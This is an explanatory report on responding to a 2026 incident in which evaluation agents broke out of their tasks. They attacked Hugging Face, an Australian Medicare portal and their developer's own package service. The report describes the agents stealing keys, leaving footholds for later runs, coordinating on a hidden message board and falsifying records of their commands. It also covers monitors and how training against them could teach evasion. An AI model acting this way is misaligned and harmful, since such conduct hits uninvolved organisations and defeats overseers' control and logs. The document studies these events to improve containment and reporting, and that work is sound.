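Anthropic reviewed past evaluation runs and found that its own models had broken into three organisations since April 2026. The earliest breach was at least three months old when Anthropic reported this on July 30.

Such a review is possible because developers keep transcripts of evaluations, mainly to score them and study the models' behaviour. To look for breaches, a reviewer can list every outside address an agent contacted and compare the list with the targets the test allowed. Any address that was not an allowed target needs an explanation, even if the agent was scored as having completed its task.

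These reviews also have gaps. Anthropic's incidents began in an outside evaluator's test environment, where the network records may belong to the evaluator. A developer that has only the transcript can read the agent's commands but may not be able to confirm what they did to a real system.

After the July intrusion, OpenAI also examined models' written reasoning (their chain of thought) to look for misbehaviour in millions of old training and evaluation runs. It said hindsight had improved its ability to find the kinds of behaviour involved in the intrusion. That doesn't show how well the same search would find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had yet recognised.

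One OpenAI finding helps explain why the agents went outside their tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents also spend longer on tasks they cannot solve, and OpenAI found that agents in longer runs were more likely to join the board, so it is hard to separate the effect of a task being unsolved from the effect of a longer run.

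### METR and Redwood Research's review

Records of commands show what an agent did, but its motive is often unclear. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who could read the agents' reasoning, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the required answers by an unintended method, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way.

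The reviewers also found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face's account refers to a single agent, which is an understandable mistake for a victim because many agents can send commands through the same outside machine.

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13, which excluded the agents' first message boards in May and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems after July 13. Nearly all the material dated from July 7 or later. The review also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise or the quality of the company's own investigation.

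The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and relied on the data it supplied. They received about 1.2 million entries from the main message board, most of them fragments of larger files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection could have missed activity that nobody had linked to the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that a simple search had linked to the board.

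To test whether the larger set was complete, the reviewers chose 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the action that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 cannot support a much more precise estimate, because even if they had traced every message, the true share could plausibly have been as low as 97 per cent. Many transcripts were also missing small parts, often because a container had reset, so the reviewers estimated that their data included a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity.

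Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read, so the reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them and checked some of its work by hand. The model produced well over a thousand pages, including errors that the reviewers missed for some time. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The reviewers found no sign that it lied to them, but said they might not have noticed if it had.

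In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. The reviewers found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. The reviewers and OpenAI may be describing different runs or logs. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not address the difference.

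OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the review, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. The reviewers said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They acknowledged that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outside reviewers, and that this influenced their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings. The review is good evidence of how the agents behaved during the week of the attack, but it does not assess how well OpenAI responded.

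### Preserving the model for later tests

The reviewers could not run the internal research model that had led the attack. OpenAI told them its own researchers could not use it either. The company had moved the model's checkpoints to restricted storage, which reduced the risk of further harm but prevented experiments. For example, nobody could test whether the agents would have attacked Hugging Face if they had known the scorer did not read their transcripts.

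Practice 5 of the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers the collection, retention and analysis of evidence. According to The Vanguard USA, the guidance's response practices include preserving model weights and the training, evaluation and deployment environments as far as an investigation requires. The environment matters because an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, its tools and the state of any shared service. If investigators reran the same model with an empty package service, it would not find the messages that had drawn other agents into the attack.

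Even if everything has been preserved, investigators may need many runs to reproduce a behaviour. If an agent attacks a shared service in 1 per cent of runs, investigators would need 299 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the attack at least once. They would also need a more secure environment than the original, because reproducing the attack means carrying it out again.

Guidance on which AI records to keep is still at an early stage. MeriTalk reports that NIST may extend its log-management guidance to cover events in a model's life cycle and forensic evidence. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop also wanted records of models' reasoning. The Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) also advises companies to preserve AI-related evidence.

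Transcripts take up fairly little storage space. A million runs of 2 million tokens each would take up 8 terabytes at about four bytes per token, while saving the full disk of every container could take far more. A developer could therefore keep transcripts from every run and save disks only when a run triggers an alert. But transcripts can contain working credentials that agents have found, so the archive needs strict access controls, and investigators should have any exposed credentials revoked.

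## Containment and recovery

Responders usually have to start removing an intruder before investigators have listed every compromised machine and stolen credential. OpenAI cleaned up its research environment twice in July 2026. Agents regained internet access about a day after their tests resumed following the first clean-up. The second clean-up was much larger, and OpenAI did not describe all of it as finished when it reported in August.

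### The steps and their order

A typical clean-up has eight steps:

1. Isolate the affected machines from the network.
2. Stop the programs or jobs the intruder controls.
3. Revoke login sessions, because a new password often leaves existing sessions open.
4. Replace every password, key and token the intruder could have read.
5. Remove footholds, which are accounts, programs or settings that would let the intruder return.
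6. Rebuild the machines from trusted copies of their software.
7. Watch for a return.
8. Decide when work may resume.

The steps overlap in practice, but their order matters. If responders replace a password while malware is still running on the laptop, the malware can read the new one. If they delete an intruder's administrator account but leave another session open, the intruder can create a new account. Sessions can last a long time. On July 9, agents obtained tokens for OpenAI's shared package service that were valid for a year.

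Replacing credentials is often the slowest step. At 15 minutes each, the 956 secrets that agents read on July 19 would take 239 hours of work to replace, so responders would start with the keys that can create other credentials or give access to model weights. OpenAI does not mention in its report whether it replaced all 956.

When the intruder is a developer's own agent, the developer can stop it because it runs on the developer's chips, whereas a human thief who loses access can try again from elsewhere. Stopping the agent doesn't remove what it left on other companies' systems. In July, agents put a program on Hugging Face's machines that fetched new commands every five seconds. Stopping the agents would have ended the commands, but the program would have stayed until Hugging Face removed it.

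The developer also has to check that an agent has stopped after being told to. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which staff order agents to stop and then test whether the agents are still active or can still reach any system. It also recommends running the drill with agents working as a team.

Some of this work has to happen before an incident. In practice 1 of their October 2026 guidance, "Design and Implement Technical Controls", NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to build ways to block, contain or terminate agents rapidly. Developers should also write a policy that sets a response to each defined scenario, and use software to enforce it automatically. Where possible, they should run agents on infrastructure that they delete after one run, and limit communication between agents to intended channels.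 Both measures would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to leave messages and stolen keys for later runs.

Under Practice 6, "Mitigate and Shut Down Undesired Activity", developers should shut down the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, revoke the credentials the agents accessed, rebuild compromised environments and remove hidden ways back in, according to National Law Review. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* adds that the pause depends on the incident's severity. Pausing similar agents makes sense because copies of one model tend to behave alike, but "similar" needs a broad definition because the OpenAI agents that regained administrator access on July 19 ran on a different model from those that had led the Hugging Face intrusion.

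### Acting at once or looking further

An intruder who notices containment has begun may delete logs or wait quietly in an account the team hasn't found, so teams facing patient human intruders sometimes watch them for days and then close every known route at the same time.

Watching helps only if responders find footholds faster than the intruder creates them. If *U* footholds are unknown at the start, responders find *f* a day and the intruder creates *c* a day, the number still unknown after *t* days is

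*U* + (*c* − *f*)*t*.

Suppose six footholds are unknown and responders find four a day. Waiting two days lets them find every foothold if a human intruder creates one new one a day, but if a group of agents creates ten a day, the number unknown rises to 18.

AI agents also do more damage during the wait. The summary that Schneier reproduces covers about 17,600 actions, an average of roughly 160 an hour around the clock. At that rate, an agent could take about 1,300 more actions while responders watched for eight hours, though many would fail.

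Responders can avoid part of this dilemma by containing a whole environment instead of individual footholds. If they stop every run in an evaluation cluster and block all traffic across its border, they can search it afterwards without giving agents more time. Containing a whole environment is much harder when its servers handle customer requests. Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team for Amazon's cloud customers, recommends preparing a decision tree in advance that covers what a company can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. An AI developer might decide, for example, to isolate evaluation clusters immediately but move customers to another cluster before isolating inference servers.

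Isolating a machine may not contain an agent that can use the same permissions elsewhere. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop wanted more work on containment by authorisation, which means withdrawing an agent's permissions across all the tools and services it uses.

Preserving evidence is another reason to delay containment briefly. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* advises companies to capture an agent's state before isolating it, and to revoke its credentials within minutes of detection. Capturing a small container's state may take seconds. Copying a terabyte of a large server's memory at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes, enough time for about 45 actions at the July pace. Responders should therefore cut that server's network access before copying its memory.

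### OpenAI's clean-up of July 5 and 6

On July 5, OpenAI's responders took the package service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They removed the shared login from new research workloads, blocked the functions agents were known to have exploited and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. The next day, OpenAI told JFrog, which develops the service's software, about the flaw that had given agents administrator rights.

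These repairs worked against the routes OpenAI knew about. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on July 6. After agents obtained the year-long tokens on July 9, their attempts to gain administrator rights with them also failed.

But agents had reached a public website at 00:06 UTC on July 8, nearly 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, through a separate, previously unknown flaw. On July 13 another unknown flaw let them run their own code on the service and become administrators again. Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's release notes for a July update list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. They may not all have played a part in the incident, but they show how incomplete the list of known flaws was on July 6.

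Patching alone was a weak defence. Suppose a service has eight flaws, responders fix two, and agents have an independent 30 per cent chance of finding each of the other six within a day. The chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 per cent. Fixing three more flaws would only lower it to 66 per cent, while removing the service would eliminate that route.

Rebuilding from a trusted copy does not solve this problem either. Salesforce's training course *Identify and Contain an Incident* describes restoring machines from a clean image that staff patched and configured before the incident. That image contains none of the intruder's changes, but it still contains any flaw that existed when staff made it. After July 5, OpenAI had good reason to think agents would attack the package service again. A plain, read-only folder of approved packages would have given the agents much less software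 to attack.

### Key material left in the cache

Agents stole the package service's signing key on July 13, a week after the rebuild, and used it to make an administrator token. On July 19, later agents regained administrator access using key material and token-making code stored in a part of the service's cache that needed no login to read. The means to decrypt the key were stored there too. The later agents' model came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next public model, but its later training was different.

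The leftover files were hard to recognise as a foothold because they did nothing until another agent used them. OpenAI notes that the agents didn't need to keep a program running on the service, since they could create new credentials at any time. A sensor looking for malware, or a review of existing accounts, could therefore have found nothing to remove. Cancelling the forged tokens would not have helped for long either, so responders had to replace the signing key and make the service reject everything signed with the old one, which also forces legitimate users to log in again.

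OpenAI learned of the theft only after the July 19 alert, so it had no specific reason to replace the key earlier. Routine replacement doesn't depend on discovering a theft. If the service had changed its key every day and rejected the old one, the copy stolen on July 13 would have stopped working by the next day. Agents could still have stolen the new key through the same flaw, but only by repeating the attack. The October guidance refers to a joint NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens, according to ExecutiveGov.

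The cache held about 20 million files and folders, too many for staff to inspect by hand. In such a case it is safer to save a copy for investigators, start the new service with an empty cache and download the packages again from their original sources. Downloads would be slow at first, and the new copies would need checking too, but old messages and keys would not be carried over.

### The second clean-up

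On July 19, responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs and disabling the evaluation. The next day, OpenAI blocked all new runs and removed ExploitGym from its list of available evaluations.

During the first hours of July 20, responders stopped six workloads that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories in the package service that agents had used for messages. One of the accounts dated from 16:48 UTC the previous afternoon. Responders deleted it at 00:55, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs. They were right to begin stopping the runs before deleting accounts, because an active agent could have replaced a deleted account.

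OpenAI's timeline records that some agent-created workloads and storage volumes were deleted at 17:11 on July 19, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the evaluation. The timing suggests that agents deleted them, but the timeline does not record who did. A search of what was still running would have missed them, so responders need the investigators' logs as well as a list of current accounts and machines.

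OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised. It also started a full rebuild of the compromised cluster and its cloud management system, database and storage. Two weeks earlier, responders had rebuilt only the package service. This time they also required virtual machines for all workloads in the research container environment, cut its outbound network access and eventually removed the package service from it.

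The models took longer to shut down. OpenAI had locked down the weights of the affected model family by July 23, and on July 25 it stopped all training and inference related to the model that had led the intrusion, including models derived from it. One checkpoint kept running until July 29, which suggests that OpenAI lacked a complete, current list of where each model was running. Such a list would have let responders stop every copy in one operation.

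OpenAI then moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began rekeying them (encrypting them with new keys). The report does not give a completion date for the rekeying.

### Hugging Face's repairs

Hugging Face could not stop the agents' runs, so it had to remove their access and repair its own systems. The table compares its work with OpenAI's two clean-ups.

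| | OpenAI, July 5–6 | OpenAI, from July 19 | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | Evaluations resumed on July 7 | Evaluation blocked; models shut down | Foothold removed from the affected clusters |
| Way in | Known flaws blocked | Package service removed | Both code-execution paths closed |
| Credentials | Agents' credentials revoked; shared login withdrawn | 22 administrator accounts removed | Affected credentials replaced; wider replacement begun |
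| Rebuilding | Package service | Cluster, database and storage | Compromised machines |

Hugging Face also introduced stricter admission controls, which are rules about which workloads a cluster may start. Agents had created workloads there with control over the underlying machines, and a suitable rule can block such a workload even when the request comes from a valid account. The company advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

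When agents have copied secrets in bulk, the investigation may have missed some, so it is sensible to replace more credentials than it has linked to the intruder. Replacing a key can also break services that still depend on the old one, so staff need to know which programs use each key.

Some evidence suggests that the repairs held. OpenAI's timeline lists no action against Hugging Face after July 13, although OpenAI did not begin stopping the evaluation until six days later. This evidence is weak because OpenAI has not said whether agents tried to return during those days.

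### After a theft of weights

Rekeying protects only the copies of the weights that the developer still holds, and its value depends on what the thief took:

| What the thief has | What rekeying achieves |
|---|---|
| The old encryption key, but no weights | The key will not open the newly encrypted copies |
| Encrypted weights, but no key | Nothing for the stolen file, which stays unreadable if the old key stays secret |
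| Encrypted weights and the key, or a readable copy | Nothing for the stolen file |

Rekeying protects against a thief with the old key only if the developer also destroys old copies and backups encrypted with that key. Many storage systems encrypt a file with one key and protect that key with a master key. Changing only the master key is quick, but a thief who has already read the file key could still open the file. Re-encrypting a one-terabyte file at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes. One machine would need almost six days to re-encrypt 500 checkpoints of that size, though several machines could share the work.

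OpenAI's report describes no theft of its model weights. The rekeying was therefore a precaution, as far as the published account goes.

A developer that loses readable weights can still reduce the harm. If someone posts the weights publicly, the developer can ask hosting companies to remove them, though other people may already have copies. It should also assume that the thief can study the model to find prompts that defeat its safety training, and that some of those prompts will work on the developer's service. The developer can strengthen the filters around the model on its service, replace the model, or do both. It cannot add filters to the thief's copy, and the thief may train that copy further to remove its refusals.

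The developer may also go to court. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) explains that weights may qualify as a trade secret. If someone has built an approximation by sending the model many questions, however, the developer has to show that it derives substantially from the original, which may require new technical methods. A copied file should be easier to identify, because experts can compare its weights directly with the original's if they can obtain it. A court can award compensation or stop a company from selling a product, but it cannot find unknown copies.

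### Checking for tampering

An intruder may change a model instead of stealing it, for example by altering its training data so that it behaves badly in certain situations. In May 2025, CISA, NSA, the FBI and international partners published guidance on protecting the data that AI systems use (CISA, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). Its recommendations include keeping records of where data came from, using digital signatures and using trusted infrastructure, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026).

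To detect later changes to a checkpoint, training software can compute the file's hash when saving it, sign the hash and store the signature on another system. If the file later has a different hash, someone has changed it or the storage has damaged it. A matching hash does not establish that the model is sound, because the software would also compute a valid hash for a model trained on poisoned data.

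To trace tampering, investigators need provenance records, which link each checkpoint to the data, code, settings and earlier checkpoint that produced it. If they learn that an intruder altered a dataset on a certain day, they can find every model trained on it afterwards and every model derived from those. Legal 500 warns that the alteration may have happened weeks or months before anyone noticed odd behaviour, and that a compromised model's output may change too subtly to distinguish from normal variation.

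Knowing when an intrusion happened can save a developer a lot of money. Suppose an intruder alters the data on day 40 of a training run that uses 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each, and staff discover it on day 70. If staff can determine the date from their records, the developer can return to a checkpoint from day 40 and lose 30 days of computing, worth $21.6 million. If they can determine only that the change happened after day 20, the developer has to return to day 20 and lose 50 days, worth $36 million.

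Code and software images need the same checks. OpenAI found that agents had replaced a trusted test image in the package service's cache with one they controlled. Any machine that requested the original by name could have received and run the replacement, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Requesting an image by hash instead of name prevents this, because the machine can reject content that doesn't match the hash. At Hugging Face, agents modified a private source-code repository and proposed a change, but nobody merged it into the main code or released it.

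In its readiness test, SANS asks companies whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their files or could only say they had found no evidence of it. Hugging Face described its container images and published packages as "verified clean", but for public models, datasets and hosted applications, it reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering. The difference is understandable because users change their own files on the platform, so an altered file may simply be an update.

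Restoring from backups works only if the intruder could not change them too. Vallas, in *Containing AI agents of chaos*, describes an incident at PocketOS in which an agent with access to a company's production database and backups wiped both in nine seconds. Vallas works for a company that sells equipment for physically disconnecting networks, but the incident supports a simpler precaution, which is to keep backups under an account that agents cannot use. Each backup of model weights is also another copy to steal. A developer might keep a few encrypted copies offline and require two people to approve access, but it would lose more work if it had to restore an older checkpoint.

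### When work may resume

Practice 7 is to "Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity". According to National Law Review, developers should:

- rebuild from verified copies of the weights, software images, tool settings and the code that connects the model to its tools
- patch or report the flaws the agent exploited
- check that monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown controls work
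- verify that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it
- record the decision to restart and the remaining risk they accept, and prepare a report on the incident.

The Vanguard USA confirms that developers should complete the checks on monitors, network restrictions and other containment before agents restart.

Replaying the incident is a sensible minimum, but it can miss new routes of attack. After OpenAI's first clean-up, the rebuilt package service would probably have passed a replay of the June attack, because OpenAI had closed the routes agents used then. The agents that escaped in July found a new one. A developer therefore also needs to let fresh agents attack the repaired environment. Practice 1 calls for testing controls with both people and AI systems before use, but allows the AI tests only where an agent that exceeds its limits could not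 harm critical systems.

A containment test with no escapes is reassuring only if the test is large. If none of 300 test agents escapes, the true escape rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 per cent, which would mean about 100 escapes in 10,000 later runs. The test agents also have to be as capable and persistent as the agents the developer intends to run.

OpenAI says the monitoring it had deployed by August, which checks models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, a separate model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in every tested run from the incident. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after learning what to look for, and its report does not give the false-alarm rates.

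OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task could drop more than 100-fold when it ran them with the instructions and supporting software from its commercial products. If 5 per cent of runs had attacked such infrastructure before, a 100-fold reduction would still leave 50 such runs in every 100,000. Instructions can therefore reduce how often network and permission controls have to stop an attack, but they cannot replace those controls.

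In its August report, OpenAI wrote that it decides separately whether to restart each workload and sets conditions on the environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. It had kept ExploitGym disabled and did not automatically clear lower-risk hacking evaluations to restart. This approach is more cautious than the one in early July, when evaluations resumed the day after the rebuilt service went online.

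Practice 7 also includes "training-safe recovery" for incidents that happen while a model is learning. National Law Review explains that recovery should neither reinforce the behaviour behind the incident nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. OpenAI's leading research model trained while the message board and the route to the internet were available, and some of its training tasks rewarded it for probing its environment. Replacing a server would not remove anything the model learned from this, but a developer could recover by returning to an earlier checkpoint and repairing the faulty tasks before training again.

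If developers penalise the model in training whenever a monitor flags it, the model might stop misbehaving, or it might learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. Both would produce fewer alerts, so developers can keep some monitors out of training and use them only to check the result.

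## Whom to notify, and how fast

By July 21, 2026, while responders were still cleaning up its research cluster, OpenAI had told the public, Hugging Face and the maker of the package service about the intrusion. Notices overlap with repairs because recipients may need to act before the investigation ends. The law sets deadlines for some notices, but developers often have to use their judgement about warning an organisation whose systems an agent has broken into.

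### What each audience can do with a notice

Affected organisations usually gain the most from early notice, because they can cancel stolen credentials, block the intruder's way in and search their logs before routine deletion. To do this, they need the times of the access, the accounts and addresses the intruder used, and a person to call. They do not need to know the intruder's motive, which may take weeks to establish.

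A software maker can fix a flaw for all its customers. But if the flaw becomes public before a fix exists, other attackers can use it against those customers.

Governments can compare the case with others, look for the thief and warn likely targets. An early report to an agency carries little risk if the agency keeps it confidential. The California Legislature, which requires incident reports, exempted them from the state's public records law.

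Investors need to know about losses that change a company's value, but an early estimate of the damage can move the share price and then turn out to be wrong. Telling the public lets people replace passwords, update software and judge how the company behaved, but it can also alert an intruder who is still in the company's systems.

Early public accounts often contain mistakes, and some of these mistakes harm bystanders. Dubach reports that Hugging Face corrected its reconstruction on July 30 to clarify that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that all evidence suggested its models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution", but the later review by METR and Redwood Research found a different main motive. Neither mistake would have mattered much in a private warning to a victim, which is a good reason to send private warnings first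 and to mark uncertain claims clearly in public statements.

### The legal deadlines

Four sets of rules matter most to a large developer with customers in the United States and Europe. The table lists them as of December 2026, with the EU's law and its voluntary code in separate rows.

| Rule | Who is covered | Event | Deadline and start of the clock | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
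| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Largely the same developers | Largely the same definition | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, in the governor's description; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | "Serious incident", such as a death or serious harm to health or property | "Without undue delay" | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
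| EU code of practice | Developers that signed its safety chapter | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | From awareness that the model was involved: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | None of its own; the Act's fines apply to breaches of the Act |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule | Companies that file public reports with the SEC | Material cybersecurity incident | 4 business days from deciding that it is material | No fixed sum; the SEC can sue |

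New York's legislature passed a stricter law than California's, and the governor's amendments then brought the two closer together (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The deadline remains a major difference (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The reports are short. The California text published by Counsel Stack and the New York provisions quoted by IRMI require the same four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

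Both states define a critical safety incident narrowly. It can be:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain causes
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
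- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Summaries of the law differ on the third item. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* includes major property damage, while Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists only death and bodily injury, as the enacted text does. The next table applies the definitions to the three events that concern an AI developer most.

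| Event | California and New York | EU code of practice | SEC rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Only if death, injury or a catastrophe follows | Yes; the code names it | Yes, if material |
| Attempted theft | Only on the same condition | Only if the break-in was itself a serious breach | Only if the break-in itself was material |
| Own agent breaks into another company | Only if it injures someone, causes a catastrophe or meets the deception test | Probably, as a cyberattack, if the Act covers the model | Not by itself, because the rule concerns a company's own systems; the victim may have to file |

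A thief could therefore copy a flagship model without triggering a report under either state's AI law, as long as nobody got hurt. The July intrusion also injured nobody, but the deception test might still apply to it because some agents falsified the record of their commands. The exception for tests may not help OpenAI, because ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking rather than deception of the company. Whether the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement, and outsiders may not learn how a developer judged it because California keeps these reports confidential.

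It is also unclear whether OpenAI had a duty to report the intrusion under European law. The AI Act excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the intrusion. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold, played a smaller part, so a duty to report might depend on what that model did.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that, before releasing a model, a developer write down the claims that the model's safety case rests on. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, even if it injured no one, and the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours. A theft of weights would almost certainly count. Many small faults might count too, and an agency could struggle to find the serious cases among them.

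A wider US duty is still pending under CIRCIA, a 2022 law that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the final rule was still under White House review on November 11. Until CISA publishes the rule, nobody can be sure whether it covers AI developers. Separate laws apply when an intruder reaches personal data. The EU's data protection law, for example, generally gives companies 72 hours to tell a regulator.

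### A theft of weights, day by day

Suppose thieves copy a US developer's flagship model in March 2027. The developer is publicly traded, has billions of dollars in revenue, has European customers and has signed the EU code.

| Date | What happens | Deadline that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 1 | An alert shows that an account read a full checkpoint without a matching job | None yet |
| Wednesday, March 3 | Investigators confirm that a readable copy left the network | EU code: first report by Monday, March 8 |
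| Friday, March 5 | Executives decide that the theft is material | SEC: public filing by Thursday, March 11 |
| Monday, March 22 | The developer learns that the thieves used the model to attack a hospital and that a patient died | New York: Thursday, March 25<br>EU code: Thursday, April 1<br>California: Tuesday, April 6 |
| Later that day | The thieves threaten a second hospital | California and New York: notice to a suitable authority, such as the police, by Tuesday, March 23 |

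The two state frontier AI laws require nothing for the first three weeks, but the investor disclosure rule requires the developer to report the theft in a public filing long before then. The developer can ask the US Attorney General to delay the filing if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

The most useful notices in the first week may be ones that none of these rules require. On March 1, the developer could ask its cloud supplier to preserve logs. On March 3, it could ask the FBI to help find the copy, and it could warn other developers about the accounts and addresses the thieves used.

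The start of each of these deadlines depends on what the company knows or decides. If analysts had dismissed the alert on March 1, no deadline would have started on March 3. The SEC tries to limit this problem by requiring companies to decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay", but no reporting deadline can help if a developer doesn't look for incidents.

### Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal

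OpenAI handled two break-ins by its agents very differently in the summer of 2026. The second involved a public website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It retrieved public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and written a small test file to the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

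| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's access | July 11–13 | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) |
| OpenAI recognised it | July 20 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI told the victim | July 20 | September 10 |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | July 21, from OpenAI | September 24, from Australia's prime minister |
| Recognition to notice | Same day | At least 29 days |
| First access to notice | 9 days | 84 days |

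WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the Medicare access to July 18, but the government's documents support the June date.

The delay left the portal exposed for at least 34 days after OpenAI recorded the flaw, until Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took it offline on September 15. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it during that time.

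Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 and called the company's response "not good enough". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's actions in July, when it published what it called preliminary findings one day after making the connection.

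A clearer difference is that Hugging Face had already discovered and announced the intrusion into its systems. Once the two companies had linked their investigations, OpenAI could hardly have kept its role private for long. Services Australia had noticed nothing, and Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The Legal 500 notes that a developer may be liable when its agent breaks into another organisation, which gives the developer a reason to be cautious about telling a victim who doesn't know. No published evidence shows that this motive influenced OpenAI.

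Workload may also have contributed to the delay. OpenAI found the Medicare case in a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and it has since informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. Without the dates of the other notices, we cannot tell whether the Medicare notice was unusually slow.

It may also have been unclear whose job it was to send the notice. In its report of August 26, two weeks after staff recorded the Medicare breach, OpenAI still listed coordinating notices to affected parties among the decisions it had to assign. The outside pressure in July is the best-supported explanation for the difference, but two cases are too few to rule out the others.

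The way OpenAI sent the notice added to the delay. It wrote at 2:42 in the morning, Australian time, to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on September 15 and rated the impact "low". The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only on September 19. OpenAI was responsible for the first part of the delay and the choice of address, but Australia was largely responsible for the nine days after the email. A call to the national cybersecurity agency, followed by a written account, would probably have shortened the delay by several days.

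Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new measures include notifying affected parties immediately. Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company would notify Australian authorities within days. Australia is considering a mandatory reporting system for such incidents, and both companies said they would welcome one.

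### OpenAI's timetable for public reports

On September 16, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which set a timetable for telling the public about its models' misbehaviour. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment teams then decide whether to publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases have no fixed deadline.

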